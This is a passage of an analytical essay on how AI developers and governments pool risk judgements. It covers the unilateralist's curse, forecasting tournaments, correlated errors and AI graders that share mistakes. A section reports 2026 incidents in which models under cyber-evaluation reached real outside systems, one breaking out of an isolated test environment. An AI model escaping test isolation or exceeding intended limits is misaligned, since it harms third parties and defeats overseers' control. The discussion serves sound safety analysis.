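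Developers who can each release a system alone form a polyarchy in this sense, and governments that can each veto a release work like a hierarchy. Sah and Stiglitz found that polyarchy does relatively better as the available projects get better. This may be why polyarchy suits ordinary business, where a failed product mostly hurts the firm that launched it, while a good idea that one firm overlooks is a loss to everybody. If frontier systems become more dangerous as they grow more capable, the available projects get worse, and the case for requiring several approvals gets stronger.

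Between these extremes lie committees in which k of n members must approve, which Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analysed. The best k depends on how often members make each kind of mistake, and on a ratio that they call β:

β = (share of bad projects × loss from a bad one) / (share of good projects × gain from a good one)

If β is 1 and members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, a simple majority is the best rule. If β is larger, the best rule requires more approvals.

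In the standard example, where good and bad steps are equally common, β is the harm of a bad step divided by the benefit of a good one. A majority of five remains the best of these rules until β reaches 5.3. Above that, four of the five should have to approve, and above 149, all five should. The case for giving everyone a veto is therefore weaker than talk of catastrophe might suggest, at least with judges this accurate. If β is more than about 4,200, even five approvals from such judges aren't enough evidence, and the group should refuse without a vote.

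In a larger committee, the best rule is closer to a simple majority. If the harm is ten times the benefit, a committee of five should require four approvals, but a committee of 101 should require only 52.

The developers can also make averaging more cautious by setting the threshold for approval above zero. With a tenfold harm, the best threshold is an average of 0.23. A bad step then goes ahead 0.3 per cent of the time, the same as when four of the five developers must approve, but the group misses only 4.3 per cent of the good steps, compared with 18.1 per cent under the four-of-five rule.

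Sah and Stiglitz assume that members report only approval or rejection, because passing on everything they know is difficult or impossible. Evaluation also takes time and money. A hierarchy needs fewer evaluations than a committee that must be unanimous, because later judges see only the projects that earlier ones have approved, but both accept the same projects. AI developers face another difficulty in sharing estimates, because the evidence behind them may contain commercial secrets.

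### The pooling rule is itself a judgment

So far the five developers have been estimating a value on a common scale. Estimates of catastrophe are usually probabilities, and some differ by a factor of a hundred or more, which makes the choice of formula for pooling them matter much more.

Suppose five forecasters put the chance that a release leads to catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 2, 10 and 30 per cent, and the developers have agreed to hold back if the pooled figure is above 5 per cent. They hold back if they use the mean, which is 8.6 per cent, but proceed if they use the median, which is 2 per cent. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of odds. Each probability is converted into odds (30 per cent becomes 3 to 7, or 0.43), the five odds are multiplied together, and the fifth root of the product is converted back into a probability. The result is 2.4 per cent, so the developers would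 proceed under this method too.

The mean makes sense if one of the five forecasters understands the situation and nobody can tell which. Each estimate then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so each gets a weight of one fifth, which gives 8.6 per cent. The most worried forecaster contributes six of those 8.6 points, which is a reason to use the median instead. If that forecaster said 90 per cent instead of 30, the mean would rise to 20.6 per cent and the median would stay at 2. But the median would stay at 2 even if that forecaster had discovered a real danger that the others had missed.

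The geometric mean of odds treats the gap between 0.1 and 1 per cent as about as large as the gap between 1 and 10 per cent. This seems reasonable for estimates that differ by large multiples, but it makes the formula sensitive to very low numbers. If the most optimistic forecaster's estimate fell from 0.1 per cent to one in a million, the pooled figure would fall from 2.4 to 0.6 per cent, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. A single estimate of zero makes the result zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* leaves out the zeros when it applies these formulas to real forecasts. A sufficiently confident optimist can therefore bring the pooled figure below almost any limit, so a procedure meant to remove the unilateralist's curse leaves part of it in place.

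None of the three formulas can give a result outside the range of the individual estimates, even when the combined evidence justifies one. Suppose five developers initially think a system is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and each runs an independent test that favours safety by 9 to 1. Each then puts the chance of danger at 10 per cent, so any average of their estimates is also 10 per cent. Together, though, the five tests favour safety by 59,049 to 1. To use this combined evidence, the developers would have to share their test results as well as their conclusions, and be sure that the tests were independent.

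The limit matters as much as the formula. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many frameworks for governing risk treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. With a limit of 10 per cent instead of 5, all three formulas would let the five forecasters' release proceed. Developers would do best to settle the limit and the formula before anyone submits an estimate, because afterwards each can see which combination gives the answer it wants.

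Published risk figures often involve a similar choice, though it is not always explicit. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, and put the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent for a state that races. They call this an evidence-based estimate and derive it from surveys of researchers. In these surveys, median forecasts of human extinction were often about 5 per cent, and between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on that scale. An earlier survey put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. No formula leads from these figures to 15 per cent, and someone who wanted a lower or higher number could cite the same surveys.

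### Did long discussion bring forecasters together?

Pooling would be less contentious if discussion first brought the estimates closer together. In theory it should, because the mathematician Robert Aumann showed that rational people with the same starting assumptions cannot keep disagreeing once each knows the others' estimates and knows that everyone is rational. Bostrom and colleagues cite this result but doubt that it applies to real disputes, mainly because people start from different assumptions.

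The Forecasting Research Institute tested this on a large scale in a tournament with 169 participants between June and October 2022. Some were experts on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons or other dangers, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They estimated the chances of various disasters, discussed them in teams, and could win money for persuading others. The organisers hoped the two groups would converge on good estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

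According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert ended with a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a few years, and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds, even among the most active. The tournament therefore produced no single figure for the risk from AI. IDM reports the result as a chance of extinction near 3 per cent, but the superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent.

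Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement blamed the format for some of this. They had exchanged written comments, often hasty, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may not have been typical. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks, which suggests that their estimates reflected a general outlook as well as evidence about AI.

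In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive design, described the following year in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The institute recruited eleven people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts concerned about it. Over eight weeks the two groups read background material, held video calls and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

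The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 (roughly, extinction or the collapse of civilisation) rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said the arguments had not caused even these changes. The disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding, because each group could summarise the other's case well. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would observe dangerous abilities in AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

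The groups agreed on more than these numbers show. Both thought AI was about 90 per cent likely to surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes much of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group had in mind what happened to many large mammals when humans arrived. These different starting points fit Bostrom and colleagues' doubt about Aumann's result.

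Pooling the two groups' final medians gives 10 per cent with the mean and 1.7 per cent with the geometric mean of odds. Hardly anybody in either group believed either figure. Both figures also depend on how many people the organisers recruited from each side, and the organisers chose equal groups to study the disagreement. If the two groups fall on opposite sides of a 5 per cent limit, half of the 22 people are on the wrong side of it, whatever the truth is. This shows how little a vote can add when the result depends on who was selected, but it doesn't measure the competence of forecasters in general, because the organisers selected people who disagreed.

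A lack of convergence isn't always bad for pooling, because people who talk for eight weeks may start to copy one another, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. IDM's report used the Delphi method, which is meant to limit this. Over three rounds in late 2025, experts rated AI risks anonymously, read their peers' reasons and revised their ratings. Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform, but it doesn't show whether someone changed an estimate because of a good argument or because most others disagreed.

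### Pooled forecasts of AI progress against outcomes

Nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2100, but 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models scored well above both groups' forecasts on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

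This weakens one reader's argument about the adversarial collaboration, which was that a case for danger is shown to be poor, or at least there is strong evidence that it is, when it fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records. The superforecasters earned their records mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and they predicted AI benchmark results less accurately than the experts did. But their error doesn't show that the concerned group is right about catastrophe. The most and least worried participants in the tournament gave similar answers to 45 shorter-term questions, so results on such questions provide little evidence about which of them is right about 2100.

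The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys in which computer scientists, economists, people from the AI industry, superforecasters and members of the public give numerical forecasts. The project will last three years, long enough to check many of the forecasts. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked the panel to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people, and the chance that AI directly causes one.

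The wording of a question can greatly affect the estimates it produces. In an early result, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw (2025)* objected to presenting the answers as probabilities, because the question had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later describe the pace of progress. Someone sure that progress will be moderate, but who expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25 per cent. The institute corrected its report, as recorded in the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The format in which people give a probability can matter even more. In a survey for the 2022 tournament, members of the public gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage. A researcher at the institute thought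 the effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such numbers.

The panel's experts and superforecasters now largely agree on the timing of artificial general intelligence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The definition required AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The agreement is weak evidence that the date is right. The institute itself said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

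If nearly everyone's forecast is too low, the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds will all be too low. For benchmarks, an organisation can partly correct this by keeping a record of pooled forecasts and outcomes, measuring the usual error and allowing for it next time. No such record exists for catastrophes caused by AI. People who underestimate AI's abilities also do not necessarily underestimate its dangers, which depend as well on safeguards and on how governments and companies respond.

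## Shared errors: when developers are wrong together

Averaging and voting cancel errors only if the judges make different ones. The experts and superforecasters who underestimated AI progress could not have corrected their error by pooling their forecasts, and neither could five AI developers who trust the same flawed test. The calculations so far treat developers' errors as independent. If developers tend to err together, the unilateralist's curse and the benefit of pooling are both weaker than calculated.

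### A common part and a private part

Each developer's error can be split into a common part and a private part. The common part is the same for every developer judging a given step, like the out-of-date sign that all five walkers read at the frozen lake. Each developer's private part is unrelated to the others', like the hole that one walker drills. Each error has a total variance of 1, as in the standard example. The error correlation, ρ (rho), is the share of that variance that comes from the common part, so the private part has variance 1 − ρ.

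When N developers average their estimates, the common part remains in full because every estimate contains it, while the private parts partly cancel. The variance of the average error is:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

The average of n independent judges has an error variance of 1/n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent judges, which is how many independent judges the N developers are worth:

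n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, five developers are worth 1.7 independent judges. However many developers there are, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is two here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the same formula and ceiling to panels of AI models that judge answers. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already shown, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

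The table gives the chance that a step worth −1 goes ahead when there are five developers.

| Error correlation ρ | Effective number of judges | Any one may proceed | One named judge decides | The average decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 57.8% | 15.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 51.1% | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 41.4% | 15.9% | 9.8% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 25.8% | 15.9% | 14.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

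Correlated errors weaken both the main argument for a single project and the main argument against it. The case for merging developers because the curse is severe assumes that their errors are largely independent, in which case pooling their estimates would be very valuable. Anyone who thinks pooling is useless because all developers think alike should also expect the curse to be mild.

As developers' errors become more correlated, the benefit of averaging their estimates shrinks proportionally faster than the harm of letting any one of them proceed. With independent errors, letting any one of five developers proceed raises the chance of a false approval by 42 percentage points compared with one judge, while averaging lowers it by 15. At a correlation of 0.9, the increase is still 10 points, but the reduction is only one. So if developers err together most of the time, replacing five free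 actors with one judge still prevents some bad releases, and pooling estimates adds little.

Adding developers makes a false approval more likely under free action but barely improves the average estimate. When developers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from five developers to twenty raises the chance of a false approval under free action from 41 to 65 per cent, because each new developer has a private error that might be the most optimistic yet. The average is wrong 9.8 per cent of the time with five estimates and 8.4 per cent with twenty.

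Correlated errors weaken pooling most when the step is very harmful. If the true value is −2, five developers who average independent estimates would wrongly favour the step about four times in a million. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, they would do so about once in 200 times, more than a thousand times as often. The claim that several developers are very unlikely to all miss a catastrophe therefore depends heavily on how independent their errors are.

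### A bias that all developers share

The common part of the error averages to zero over many steps, making all the developers too optimistic on some and too cautious on others, whereas a shared bias is always in the same direction. If every developer overestimates the value of a release by 1.5, the estimates of a step worth −1 centre on +0.5. A single judge then approves the step 69 per cent of the time, the average of five independent estimates is positive 87 per cent of the time, and if any one of the five may proceed, the step goes ahead 99.7 per cent of the time.

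Pooling makes the decision worse here. A single biased judge still holds back 31 per cent of the time, when its private error is pessimistic enough to outweigh the bias. Averaging the judges' estimates shrinks the private errors, so they outweigh the bias less often.

Pooling helps only if the shared bias is smaller than the harm. With a bias of 0.5, averaging reduces false approvals of the same step from 30.9 to 13.2 per cent. With a bias of exactly 1, which equals the harm, the estimates centre on zero, and both a single judge and the average are wrong half the time. Shared optimism therefore undermines pooling most when a step is only mildly harmful. For a step worth −3, even a bias of 1.5 leaves the pooled estimate well below zero.

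The pooled estimate can also be more accurate than a single judge's and still lead to more wrong decisions. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) models judges who may be both biased and correlated, and measures accuracy by mean squared error. With a bias of 1.5 and independent private errors, this error is 3.25 for one judge and 2.45 for the average of five, so the average is typically closer to the truth. But the average is also on the wrong side of zero more often, and the release decision depends on which side of zero the estimate falls.

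If the developers knew the size of their bias, they could correct for it by raising the threshold. Requiring an average above 1.5 instead of 0 would bring false approvals back down to 1.3 per cent. But they can't know how large the bias is without a record of catastrophes to compare their estimates with.

### Who becomes a developer

AI developers may share an optimistic bias because, as Bostrom and colleagues noted, people who think a technology is a bad idea may never develop the means to use it. This selection can produce a large bias even when everyone starts out unbiased. Suppose a hundred equally competent groups consider whether to start building frontier AI, the true value of doing so is −1, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. About 84 groups conclude that it would do harm and turn to other work, while the other 16 become developers. The developers' average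 error is about 1.5, the same as the bias in the example above, even though the errors of all one hundred groups average to zero. All 16 would agree that the work was worth doing, and an outsider who saw only them might take their agreement as strong evidence that it was.

The real effect is probably smaller. Developers have learned a great deal since they started, and new evidence reduces the influence of a mistaken first impression. If a developer's current estimate weighted its first impression and new, unbiased evidence equally, the bias would be about 0.76, and pooling would help again. Many groups also stayed out of the field because they lacked money or skilled people, not because of their view of the risk.

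Not everyone who enters the field thinks the risk is low. Some, like Dario Amodei of Anthropic, want to influence the industry's safety standards. People who reason this way are still a selected group, but they share the belief that their own participation does more good than harm. They may see the danger clearly and still overestimate how much their safeguards or influence will reduce it.

The same process could continue inside a company if employees who think its releases are too dangerous are more likely to leave. A new generation of developers would then be more optimistic than the last without anyone having changed their mind. This mechanism is plausible but hasn't been measured, and staff who stay to restrain their employer would weaken the effect.

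### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

The best-known test of whether separate teams err independently comes from software. Engineers had hoped that critical systems could run several separately written programs at once and use the majority's answer, assuming that different programmers would make different mistakes. To test this, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had programmers at two American universities separately write 27 programs to the same specification for a simplified missile-defence problem.

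Knight and Leveson ran each of 27 programs on a million test cases, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as independence would predict. In two cases, eight programs failed. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and programmers working separately made mistakes in the same places.

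Voting still helped. Based on the published failure counts, a single program failed on average about 700 times in a million, and a majority of three programs failed about 37 times, a nineteenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed only about once in a million. A safety case that assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

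The experiment also shows a weakness in using a single number to describe shared error. On nearly all inputs none of the programs failed, but on a few difficult inputs many failed at once. AI developers might likewise make unrelated mistakes about ordinary models but the same mistake about an unusual one, such as a model that performs below its ability on tests. An average correlation over past releases would then underestimate shared error for the release where it matters most.

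In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separate teams were more alike than people expected, but experiments that give many teams the same data have found the opposite. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds for these players to nearly three times the odds. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The teams made different and mostly defensible choices about which other factors to take into account.

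Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave one set of brain scans to 70 teams, who tested the same nine hypotheses. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way, and their conclusions varied considerably. In prediction markets on how many teams would report significant results, researchers overestimated the number, even those who had analysed the scans themselves. So the teams' conclusions contained plenty of private error, and the researchers who traded shared an optimism about what the teams would find.

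If this carries over to AI, five companies that looked at identical safety tests would still reach different estimates, and averaging would cancel some of the difference. But disagreement reflects only the errors that the estimates don't share. If the football records or the scans were misleading, all the teams' results would be off in the same direction, and the spread between them would look the same. Close agreement is just as hard to interpret. At a correlation of 0.9, five developers' estimates lie close together, but their average is wrong almost as often as a single developer's estimate.

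Judges who start out independent can also become alike by seeing one another's answers. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Swiss geography and crime, and let them revise their answers over five rounds. Some saw the others' answers or the average. Those students' estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become much more accurate. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites this work among the evidence that seeing other people's predictions can make a crowd less accurate.

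Later researchers were less pessimistic. Simon Farrell replied in the same year that the individual students had become more accurate, even if the group had not. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) found in a larger experiment with 1,360 people that the average estimate improved when everyone had equal influence. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's estimate, which helped or harmed depending on whether the person was right. A frontier company whose releases all the others watch could have a similar influence.

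Farrell's point matters for the curse because the curse depends on the highest individual estimate. If the five developers in the standard example each moved their estimate halfway towards the group's average, the average would be as accurate as before, but the chance that at least one of them wrongly goes ahead would fall from 57.8 to about 20 per cent. Social influence can therefore protect a group whose members act separately, even when it doesn't improve their pooled estimate.

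Real forecasters also gain less from pooling than they should if their errors were independent. In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) used data from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional economic forecasters. The real crowd had only a moderate advantage over its members, while simulated crowds of unbiased forecasters beat most of their members in practically every forecast.

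### When AI models grade the tests

Safety tests can produce far more transcripts than people can read, so developers use AI models to grade some of them. If the graders make the same mistakes, companies with separate staff and models could overlook the same danger.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. The errors of different companies' models may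 therefore become more similar as the models improve.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures the effective number of independent judges in a panel of nine AI judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A developer who saw all nine agree on those items would have had good reason to trust their answer.

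Confidence does not reliably distinguish shared mistakes from correct answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares an OpenAI model with several of Anthropic's on 46 difficult science questions. On six questions, all four models were wrong, and when models from the two companies chose the same wrong answer, they tended to repeat it when asked again. The sample was small and the comparison exploratory, so this is only weak evidence of how common such errors are.

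Spiro studied forecasts, which are closer to risk judgments than exam questions are. He asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three also shared a bias toward overestimating how likely events were.

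Spiro compares the 0.77 with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. He measures an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An event nobody could have foreseen therefore counts as a shared error, even if the models reasoned independently. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50 per cent chance would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure. Spiro also looked for signs that AI models had pulled human forecasts towards their own biases after the launch of ChatGPT. He found none, but his test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated.

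A panel of models can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the others often outvoted it. The comparison slightly favours the single model, because the researchers knew which model was best only after marking the answers. A company choosing a grader for a new kind of danger would not know that in advance.

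In the result most relevant to safety testing, Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company. The judges were grading answers to exam questions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to grading transcripts for dangerous behaviour. But the mechanism would be the same if the grader and the tested model both failed to recognise a kind of harmful behaviour. Using a grader from another company would help less than one might hope.

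### What AI developers have in common

Frontier companies judge their models by similar methods. Anthropic published a framework of capability thresholds in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The thresholds differ, but all three frameworks concentrate on a few dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and rely heavily on tests before release. All three companies could therefore miss a danger that falls outside those categories or appears only after months of use.

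Daniel Singer and Luca Garzino Demo argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) that groups with uniform methods settle too early on whatever the first results favour. For decades, for example, most researchers believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, partly because an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters continued to support the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right. The companies' shared reliance on tests before release could lead them into a similar error if those tests were misleading.

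The companies also share people. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers continue to move between the leading laboratories. They bring their skills and probably also their assumptions about which risks are serious. The spread of shared assumptions is hard to separate from the spread of good practice, because researchers who bring a better test to a new company make the companies' errors smaller as well as more alike.

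Shared outside evaluators also link developers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It had also worked with Redwood Research to assess how OpenAI's models behaved in a security incident in July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it was planning an independent review by METR of its own incidents. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) intended to use METR for a third review.

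METR may well be the best choice for each of these reviews, and its experience with one company could improve its work for the next. But three favourable reports from METR would be weaker evidence than favourable reports from three organisations with different methods, because a blind spot in METR's approach could affect all three of its reports. Evaluation methods are still immature. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports many doubts about the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators.

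### Four companies and one test environment

In 2026 four of the largest AI developers made the same mistake through the same contractor, Irregular, which tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Irregular placed models in simulated networks that were supposed to have no internet connection. The networks were connected, and in a small number of runs the models gained access to outside organisations' real systems, usually after mistaking them for part of the exercise.

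Anthropic found the problem first. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had affected real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that Irregular had notified it of a similar incident and of related ones at other laboratories. Meta disclosed an incident a day later, and a spokesperson named Irregular as the source of the error, according to Hamit (2026) in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*.

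Google's case became public only in September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, and that Irregular said all four developers' disclosures concerned the same issue. Irregular had refused to go into details in August when Martin asked whether other clients had had the problem (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026).

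The number of incidents is still disputed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario and argues that the cases were not materially separate, but Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The shared cause is what matters for error correlation. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said this cause was isolation controls that had not been configured for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

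Two other cases from the same summer had different causes. UK AISI deliberately gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic internet access in its tests, and some of the models went beyond the limits it had intended. It described its test settings as common practice in the field, so other evaluators may have faced the same risk. In OpenAI's July incident, the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of a test environment that really was isolated, and reached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

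Counting the Irregular cases as four independent failures would exaggerate what they show about AI models. As Constantin points out, four laboratories each losing control of a model would be evidence about the models' abilities, while one badly configured test environment is mainly evidence about a supplier. But the cases are more worrying together than separately as evidence about the companies' precautions. Four companies with large security teams all relied on the false belief that the tests were isolated, and their agreement added almost nothing to the evidence for it.

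The problem was also easy to miss. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run. A company that checked a few hundred transcripts would probably have found nothing and become more confident.

Sharing a contractor also has advantages. Suppose each contractor has a 5 per cent chance of making such a mistake. If four companies each use a different one, the chance that at least one company is affected is 18.5 per cent, but the chance that all four are is about six in a million. If they share a contractor, both chances are 5 per cent. As with the unilateralist's curse, correlation lowers the chance that at least one developer goes wrong but raises the chance that they all do. Sharing a contractor also means that one company's discovery can protect the others. Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had disclosed the separate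 Hugging Face incident, and Irregular notified the other affected developers within days of hearing from Anthropic.

### No measured value of ρ for developers

The Irregular cases show that developers can share an error, but not how often this happens. The errors also concerned the safety of a test environment, not the value of a release. No measured value of ρ for AI developers' risk estimates is known. Measuring it would require several companies to estimate the same quantities many times, and outcomes to compare with their estimates. But companies mostly assess their own models and rarely publish a numerical estimate of overall risk.

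Correlations from other settings imply a wide range of error rates. If developers' errors were correlated at 0.1 to 0.3, like those of the human forecasters Spiro cites, five developers acting on their average estimate would take the bad step in the standard example between 3 and 7 per cent of the time. At 0.77, his figure for AI models, they would take it 13 per cent of the time, not far below the 15.9 per cent for one judge. If any one of the five could proceed alone, the chance of the bad step being taken would be 54 per cent at a correlation of 0.1 and 32 per cent at 0.77.

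Developers could measure the correlation between their errors on smaller questions that have answers within months, such as how a new model will score on an outside test or how soon somebody will get past its safeguards. They would also need to record each developer's average error, because calculating a correlation subtracts it out. Five companies that were all too optimistic by the same amount on average could still have a ρ of zero.

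## One project as the only judge: what it removes and what it leaves

The unilateralist's curse needs several parties who can each act alone, so letting only one of them decide ends it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately arbitrary rule under which the tallest person able to take the step does so if they think its value is above zero, and everyone else holds back. The rule works because the outcome no longer depends on the highest estimate. In the standard example, the rate of false approvals falls from 57.8 per cent to 15.9 per cent, the rate for a single judge.

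If the tallest of five people decides for the group, nobody corrects that person's errors and biases. A consolidated project has the same weakness, and it may also prevent the other four estimates from ever being made. Under the tallest-person rule, the other four people still form their own estimates, which somebody could consult later even though they don't act on them.

### Between one chief and a pooled staff

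Bostrom and colleagues chart the expected payoff of six strategies for a group of five, where the payoff is the value of a step multiplied by the chance that the group takes it. The best realistic strategy is for the five to share all their information and act on their best joint estimate. The tallest rule does nearly as well, according to the chart's caption, although the group's members never communicate.

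How close depends on which steps come up. Suppose true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as Bostrom and colleagues assume elsewhere in the paper. We can then compare each strategy's average payoff with that of someone who always knew the true value.

| How the five decide | Share of the best possible payoff |
|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 53% |
| The tallest decides | 71% |
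| Each acts alone, but only above the best threshold | 83% |
| A majority decides | 88% |
| All share their information | 91% |

By this measure, the tallest rule achieves a little under half the improvement that full sharing would bring. "Close" therefore overstates how well the rule does, though it is much better than letting everyone act freely.

A consolidated project could fall anywhere between 71 and 91 per cent. If its chief executive decides based on their own reading of the evidence, the project works like the tallest rule. If it acts on the average of separate estimates from five internal teams, it works like the group that shares everything. Merging also has the advantage that colleagues can show each other test results that competing companies would keep secret.

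But colleagues are likely to make the same errors more often than competitors do, because they use the same tests and answer to the same managers. Acting on the teams' average estimate achieves 79 per cent of the best possible payoff if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, but only 72 per cent if it is 0.9, which is hardly better than leaving the decision to the chief.

### Governments voting inside the project

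In MacAskill's plan, which Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out in detail, the United States has 52 per cent of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. The tallest rule therefore applies to them, with the United States as the tallest. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the plan deliberately gives other countries real influence over only a few decisions, which should make it easier to accept and less bureaucratic.

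Those few include deploying a model, releasing its weights and choosing the basic values that the project trains it to follow, and each needs the agreement of at least six of the nine founding members. Leaving aside the separate requirement for two thirds of the votes, suppose that a release needs the agreement of the United States and at least five others, and that all nine governments judge it independently, each as accurately as a developer in the standard example. The project then approves a bad release 0.06 per cent of the time. It misses a good one 18.0 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than a single government would.

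These figures depend on each government having its own evidence. If they all rely on the same briefing from the project, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the bad release goes ahead more than 11 per cent of the time. Intelsat, the plan's model, may have had some of this weakness. Its member states voted, but a private American company, COMSAT, managed the system for the first 15 years, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*.

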